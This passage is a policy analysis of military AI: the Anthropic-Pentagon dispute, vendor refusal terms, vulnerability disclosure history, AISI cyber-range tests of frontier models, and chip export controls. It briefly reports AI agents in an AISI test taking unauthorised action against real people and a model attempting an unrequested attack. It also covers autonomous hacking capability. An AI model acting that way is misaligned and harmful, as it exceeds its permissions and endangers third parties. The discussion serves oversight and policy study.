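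OpenAI also planned to keep more technical control than Anthropic had. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI could notice some misuse that Anthropic could not. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, having lost the business to OpenAI hours earlier, but outsiders cannot check how the filters work on a classified network.

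Google also accepted broad terms, eight years after leaving Maven. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement allowed any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly specified that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google had no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

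In September 2026, The Intercept reported on contracts it had obtained, which showed the terms OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted. They include a request for "minimal refusal rates", where a refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. The Pentagon has good reason to want a low rate, because an analyst studying a chemical attack needs a model that will discuss chemical weapons. But the overall rate includes both mistaken refusals of requests like the analyst's and correct refusals of illegal orders. Trained refusals are the vendor control that holds up best on a classified network, and the Pentagon is asking vendors to weaken them.

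An any-lawful-use clause still bars illegal uses, so its effect depends on how much the law prohibits and who interprets it. The law does little to restrict agencies' purchases of Americans' data, so an agency can keep its promise to follow the law and still do much of what Anthropic feared. On a classified network, the department's own lawyers will usually decide whether a use is lawful, and the vendor will not know that the question came up.

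Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers' position, or at least worried about the precedent. They filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### NSPM-11 and the power to switch off

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI, NSPM-11, set a general rule on part of the dispute. Vendors need the government's approval to disable or alter an AI system that the national-security agencies use. The memorandum is an order to agencies, so the rule binds a company only after an agency writes it into the company's contract.

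The rule changes little where the vendor has already handed over the model, since Anthropic could not have altered Claude on those networks anyway. It matters more for services that a vendor runs in its own cloud, where engineers could tighten a filter overnight and change the answers that thousands of military users get. Any large customer would want warning of such a change.

But the rule also restricts a vendor that has a good reason to act. Suppose OpenAI discovered that its model was misreading a common type of map. It could tell the department, but it would need approval before correcting the fault. If it found that an agency was breaking a surveillance clause, it could not cut off access without approval, which might have to come from that same agency. It could complain, sue or decline to renew the contract, all of which take time.

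### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that a company that decides which lawful operations its software may support is making public policy without a public mandate. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse funding, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Another company might use the same power in ways that Anthropic's supporters would dislike, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally.

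Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. If that account is accurate, a commander could have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the department. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but it should not expect to keep that business while controlling lawful military uses of its product.

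Anthropic's defenders reply that elected officials have not made many of these decisions. Congress has never voted to permit mass analysis of Americans' data with language models. It passed its surveillance laws before the technology existed, and agencies are using the gaps in those laws. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* makes this argument. A company that refuses to take part is not overruling a democratic decision if elected officials have not made one, and sellers do not normally have to supply their products for every lawful use.

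This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company's limits depend on its own judgement and finances. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, and only its own choice kept it from dropping the other two. Its rules also applied only to Claude. The government's argument has a similar weakness, because it relies on Congress, courts and inspectors general to supervise the executive, and they have trouble supervising activities they can't see.

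The Pentagon replaced Claude in about six months, which both sides also have to explain. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but a supplier that can be replaced that quickly does not have much of a veto. The department could have let the contract end and used ordinary procurement rules to deal with subcontractors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The D.C. Circuit's majority had a point that tracing Claude through every contractor's systems would be slow, but that is a reason to plan an orderly replacement and does little to show that the company was a security threat.

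The speed of the replacement is at least as much of a problem for the view that companies can check the state by refusing. Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it objected to, which may be reason enough for a company to refuse, but the Pentagon could still pursue those uses with other models. Refusal would limit the government only if every company with a good enough model insisted on the same terms, and each has a strong commercial reason to accept a contract that another turns down. The designation gives them another reason, because they have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

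The refusal had some effect. It made public a negotiation that would otherwise have stayed secret, and OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms after people compared its deal with Anthropic's position. The dispute also gave members of Congress a concrete example when they drafted rules for military AI in June, though some had wanted such rules for years. These effects came from publicity, and a company could have produced some of them by explaining its objections while still selling the model.

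Replacement will not always be this easy. In Maven, Claude mostly read documents and turned requests into queries, which several companies' models do well. Mythos was harder to replace, at least for a while. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the budget office was reportedly preparing ways for agencies to use it. A company with a model that nobody else can match has far more power to set conditions. Hegseth's objection to unelected executives limiting the armed forces would also be strongest in that situation.

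## Can a government restrict hacking capability that its own agencies use?

Mythos stood out for its ability to find software flaws, which helps both people who protect computers and people who break into them. Many governments do both. The US National Security Agency (NSA) hacks foreign targets for intelligence and also protects the networks that hold American secrets. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, hacks foreign targets too, and includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises hospitals and companies on keeping hackers out. If officials decide that a model is too good at hacking for general release, some of their colleagues will want to use it because it is good at hacking.

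### Why an agency keeps a flaw secret

Suppose an NSA researcher finds a flaw in a popular email program that lets a stranger read other people's messages. The agency can tell the company that makes the program, which will send its customers a correction, called a patch. Or the agency can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and use it to read a foreign ministry's email. Finding the flaw takes the same work either way, and even a defender may have to build a working exploit to convince the company that the flaw is real.

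An intelligence agency can't have a software flaw fixed in American hospitals and keep using it for long to read a foreign ministry's email, because the same patch protects both. If the agency says nothing about the flaw, both stay exposed. The agency can have good reasons for secrecy, since it might get advance warning of an attack from the email, and a replacement flaw could take months to find. But the case for secrecy depends heavily on nobody else finding the flaw.

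Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of flaws reported by more than one person and put the rate at 15 to 20 percent. Both estimates predate AI models that can search code on their own, so the rate is probably higher now.

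### EternalBlue

An agency can also lose the exploit itself. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years, and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the NSA kept the exploit.

By August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained a collection of NSA hacking tools, and the public still doesn't know how. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

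In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding payment. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

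The NSA doesn't deserve all the blame. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry, and NotPetya had other ways to spread, so it would have done damage without EternalBlue. But the patch came only after the theft. If the NSA had reported the flaw earlier, hospitals that were slow to install updates could have had years to do it instead of about two months.

Other states may also capture a tool without anyone announcing it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after observing an NSA attack.

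### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The process has existed in some form since 2010 and was in place while the NSA was using EternalBlue, but the White House did not publish a full charter until November 2017.

Under that charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to an NSA-run secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to object. If the agencies can't agree, the case goes to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies: Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, and the White House budget office. The board can decide by majority vote, and an agency that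 loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year.

The members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm an attack would do, and whether users would install a patch. They compare this with the flaw's value for intelligence or policing, and ask whether agencies could get the same information another way. They also consider the damage to relations with companies and allies if the secret came out.

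Civilian departments hold most of the seats on the review board, although several have intelligence offices of their own. The exemptions are a bigger weakness. An agency can withhold a flaw from review if it has promised a private supplier or a foreign partner not to reveal it. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to open a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. An agency that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason to buy the use of a tool without the details of how it works. The charter also exempts some sensitive operations and has a classified annex.

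The process is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. Congress does require yearly figures. The first public figures, for fiscal year 2023, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws but not how many it had kept secret.

AI will make this much harder to manage. In a speech prepared for November 3, 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him saying that AI allows people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Many of those flaws were surely minor, but ten agencies that discuss flaws one at a time could not handle anything like that number. The process also applies only to the flaws that a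 model finds for an agency, and it was not designed to decide who should have the model.

Britain's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws gives the defensive side more formal power. GCHQ said in 2018 that it starts from a presumption of disclosure and that the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, who is still part of GCHQ, chairs the committee for the hardest cases. Chinese law gives the government an advantage. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that this ministry shares the reports with the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations.

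### Dual_EC_DRBG

The equities process covers flaws that agencies find or buy, but the NSA also appears to have planted one in a civilian standard. Encryption depends on random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, approved four methods for generating random numbers. One of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, relied on two fixed numbers whose origin nobody had explained.

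Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both at Microsoft, showed in 2007 that whoever chose those two numbers could also hold a secret third number that would let them predict the rest of the method's output from a small sample. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of having such a number. In 2013, after the Snowden leaks, The New York Times reported that the NSA had written the standard and built in the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it.

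Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never admitted to planting the weakness, although its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 was regrettable.

Another intruder then took advantage of it. In 2015 the firewall maker Juniper Networks found that somebody had secretly altered its code. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that the intruder had replaced one of the fixed numbers, and so could read traffic through the firewalls with a different key. Even if the NSA was right that nobody else could use its key, it had not allowed for someone replacing the number that the key depended on.

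NIST was a civilian agency with a good reputation and no hacking mission, but the law required it to consult the NSA, and it had too little cryptographic expertise of its own to question the advice. Outside experts who reviewed the affair told NIST to hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA. Governments that test AI models for hacking ability face a similar problem, because many of the people who understand the tests best work for agencies that hack.

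### What the newest models can do

The best public evidence on AI hacking comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body the government set up in its science department in 2023. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos.

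By December the models were beating much stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a network with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, and Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

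The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Security software ran on the network, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. One standard Windows protection was off because it clashed with the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. A setup mistake let the models reach internal services without breaking through the outer defences. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human guide could improve the results.

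Tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware also show a large improvement. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. The results suggest that these models can now break into many networks whose defenders are not watching closely, but still can't break into the best-protected targets.

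Hacking ability doesn't stay exclusive to the leading companies for long. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI (2026)). It warned that this finding did not show whether open models would also match the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Criminals are already using the AI tools they can get. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the rise doesn't show that criminals have anything like the abilities in the December test.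 But it does suggest that restricting a frontier model gives defenders months at most, which are useful mainly if they spend them patching.

### Who gets the models first

Anthropic initially gave Mythos to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. By June 2 it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). AISI also had early access, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. It could compare the model with earlier ones because it had run the same kinds of test since 2023.

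On the same day in June, President Trump signed an order that gave American agencies a formal role in assessing models' hacking ability. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) to create a classified test of that ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They need only consult NIST. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers may submit such models for review up to 30 days before wider release.

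The review is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still finds "significant institutional architecture" in the order. A company that wants government contracts may also find the review hard to refuse. A personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), describes Washington "pulling the plug" on the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable in June, before a return in July with government involvement. That would be a much stronger measure than a voluntary review, but one blog is not enough evidence that it happened.

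The order also has a defensive part. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to set up a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, according to WSGR Data Advisor. If it works, it would help defenders find and patch flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up. The NSA would also learn of many flaws before companies patch them.

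The public knows much less about what intelligence agencies do with these models. News reports in April about the NSA's use of Mythos did not establish whether the agency was checking its own networks or attacking other people's. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but that does not show that it did.

The evidence about rival states is better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Anthropic could detect this because the hackers used its commercial service. It can't monitor a classified American network in the same way, so the public record will tend to show foreign governments hacking with AI and contain little about the American government doing so.

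### Testers and hackers

The United States and Britain both have a civilian body that tests models, but they separate it from their hacking agencies in different ways.

| Body | Parent | Role in testing models | Hacking role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Tests models, sometimes jointly with AISI | None |
| NSA | US Defense Department | Helps set the classified test and the threshold | Hacks foreign targets |
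| AISI | Britain's science department | Tests models and publishes many results | None |
| NCSC | GCHQ | Advises AISI on its cyber ranges | None itself, but other parts of GCHQ hack foreign targets |

In Britain, the main tester, AISI, answers to a minister who does not run the intelligence agencies. The separation isn't complete, since the NCSC helped review the security of the Zero Energy network, and Adam Beaumont, AISI's director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. But AISI published the result, the costs and a long list of caveats, so outsiders can dispute its conclusions. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), issued at the same time, warned organisations that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus" for them.

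In the United States, CAISI still tests models. It and AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. But the most important decision under the June order is which models count as dangerous, and the NSA has a leading role in making it, while CAISI's parent organization has an advisory role. NIST had more formal authority over Dual_EC_DRBG than an advisory role would give it, and it still approved the standard.

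It makes sense to classify the test, because published questions could end up in a model's training data and a detailed description of the tasks might help attackers. Those risks don't explain why the rules for the review should be secret too. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House in September to release them, on the grounds that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes its own. It would be especially useful to know whether the framework forbids testers from passing what they find to the NSA's hackers, which outsiders can't tell now, because the agency could use the 30 days of early access to have a new model look for flaws in foreign systems.

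A government that keeps hacking models from the public still has to contain them when its civilian laboratories test them. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack nobody had asked for, and changed its security.

### The White House Accord

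On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the reviews will be both internal and external. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

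Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls, which would define what the auditors should check, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

Companies made all of these promises, and none of the reported ones binds a government agency. Four of the six signatories have also agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. An auditor could examine how such a company trains the version of its model that it sells to the Pentagon, and how well it protects the model's parameters from theft before delivery. After delivery, the auditor would need a security clearance and the government's permission.

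If the Pentagon further trains a company's model in its own data centres, the company's auditor may have nothing to inspect. The January standards could require companies to put audit rights into their government contracts, but the agencies would have to agree, and they have spent 2026 demanding that vendors impose fewer conditions.

The choice of who oversees the industry adds to the conflict of interest. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also taking part (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the official leading the administration's AI work also has a duty to make sure American spies have the best tools.

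### Does using the technology make a better regulator?

The practical argument for involving intelligence agencies is strong. Few civilian officials have broken into a well-defended network, and a test designed without that experience could easily miss what matters. The agencies also use their skills for defence. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw that it could have kept secret and exploited, and it publicly took credit for the report. An agency that relies on a model also has a reason to care whether foreign spies can steal or tamper with it.

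The argument about motive is weaker than the one about expertise, because the NSA had strong reasons to protect EternalBlue but still lost it. Losing a model could be worse. Microsoft could patch the one flaw that EternalBlue used, but no single patch would stop a stolen model from searching for new flaws. The model would, however, need powerful chips to run, and it would gradually fall behind the newer models used by defenders. Governments would also have to protect every additional copy on their networks.

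Using a capability can also distort an agency's judgement about it. The agency might set the danger threshold too high because it wants its suppliers to move quickly, or too low because it wants a model to itself, delaying public access while its own hackers use the model. If the test and the threshold are both secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agency has made either mistake.

The NSA's staff seem to have understood the weaknesses behind EternalBlue and Dual_EC_DRBG very well. The agency went wrong in deciding what to do with that knowledge, when most of the benefit went to its own operations and most of the risk fell on hospitals and companies that had no say. That is a good reason to let intelligence agencies help design the tests, but not decide which models are too dangerous to release or which flaws to keep secret.

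## Do export controls keep AI capability from rival militaries?

The United States relies mainly on export controls to limit what foreign militaries can do with AI. The White House can ask American companies to hold back a dangerous model, but it has no such influence over Chinese laboratories. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports of the chips that train and run large models and the machines that make those chips. The main target is China, which American officials said in 2022 was using advanced computing to develop weapons and speed up military planning.

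### From a chip design to a server in China

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, designs them in California. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. American export law still applies to the finished chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law covers a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, and every advanced chip factory relies on some.

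The exporter first works out how powerful the chip is, usually by calculating its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The exporter also checks where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters, then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Defense, State and Energy departments can also review the application. For some goods BIS applies a "presumption of denial", refusing a licence unless the applicant has an unusually good reason, and for others it decides case by case.

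The licence names an end user, but once the chips arrive, BIS depends on company records, tip-offs and occasional visits to learn whether they are still there. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist noted in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

It would be harder still to control models this way, because a model can be sent across a border as a file and a licence requirement does not stop theft. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The control never covered open-weight models, since American export law generally does not restrict published information. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026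 the administration formally removed most of the framework, including the entry for model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Four years of changing limits

The first rule, issued on October 7, 2022, set limits on a chip's speed and on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so slower links no longer exempted a chip. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also applied to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the firm is. The Bureau reminded exporters of this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

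Nvidia then designed the H20, a processor that is slower but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need.

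The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government (JD Supra). The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

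The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law in January. It moved chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait and that it will ship no more than half as much to China as to those customers. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The sale must also comply with the existing bans on military users, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

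The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not who will use it. That depends on the Chinese buyer, and a Chinese cloud company seems very unlikely to turn away China's army, the PLA, because of a promise to Washington. The fee also gives the US government a financial interest in approving sales, including dangerous ones it is supposed to refuse.

### Legal sales in 2026

BIS approved far more chips than China received. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. The approvals, granted from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000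 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so the Commerce Department approved sales to firms that the Pentagon links to the PLA. Being listed is weak evidence that a particular chip will serve the army, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were listed only after BIS had approved their licences. Still, BIS does not seem to have reviewed the sales slowly or reluctantly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

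Beijing then did more than Washington to limit the trade. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

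Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the company gave no reason. It also relays a report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. An H200 costs well over $20,000, so $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 120,000 of them. If the reported count is right, most of the chips in Hong Kong must have been unsold or sold in another period. In early December 2026, a Chinese company could still apply for H200s under the January rule, but Nvidia was not shipping any.

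### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said until recently that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

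SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, has a much higher estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power the chips draw. The estimate comes from a model that tracks where each chip is made and where it goes, and it excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming that each draws a kilowatt. An H100 with its share of the server draws closer to 1.3 kilowatts, and newer chips draw more, so the number is probably closer to a million or lower. Outsiders can't check the model, which SemiAnalysis sells, but even if the estimate is several times too high,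 the true number would still exceed the number of H200s that China has bought legally.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and mostly legal. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without owning any of them, then bring the finished parameters home. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the US government deliberately chose much of this system. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling. Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

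Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is roughly correct, the controls have been porous but have also forced Chinese developers to get much of their compute by expensive or risky routes.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to stop companies with a Chinese parent from getting around export controls by renting compute. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to these companies. Data centres that already supply them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an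 exception for American buyers.

"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that operate as one count together, but a customer could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated companies. Chips spread out this way are poorly suited to training a frontier model, which needs many thousands of closely linked chips. They might be enough to adapt an existing model to military data, although an army would risk exposing secret data by putting it on a rented foreign server.

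### What the PLA has bought

Procurement records are the best public evidence of which chips the Chinese military uses. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs from Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The PLA then depended on American hardware, which it bought through ordinary middlemen.

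The controls did not end these purchases. Reuters reviewed Chinese tenders in January 2024 and found military bodies, state laboratories and universities still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips in tiny quantities. One PLA unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and one H100, and Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under American sanctions for its military work, had bought six A100s to train a model.

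In October 2025 Reuters also looked at patents. Over two years, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at universities with close military ties had mentioned the A100 in 35 applications and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. Some of the A100s may have arrived before the ban. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had read several hundred PLA tenders, told Reuters that more contractors now claimed to use only Chinese hardware.

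These records leave out the PLA's most sensitive purchases, so they can't show how many chips it has, but they show why chip controls work badly against small military projects. A licensing system that stops 99 percent of shipments would still let through enough chips for a laboratory that needs six. The modules that steer drones are cheaper and easier to get than the A100 or H100, as the Nvidia part that Ukraine found in a Russian drone suggests.

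### Borrowed models

An army can also skip training its own model and download one that somebody else has published, which chip controls cannot prevent. The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a military chatbot based on Meta's Llama, which Reuters reported on in November 2024. Researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders. The project was small and relied on an old model, and nobody outside China has shown that any military unit used ChatBIT.

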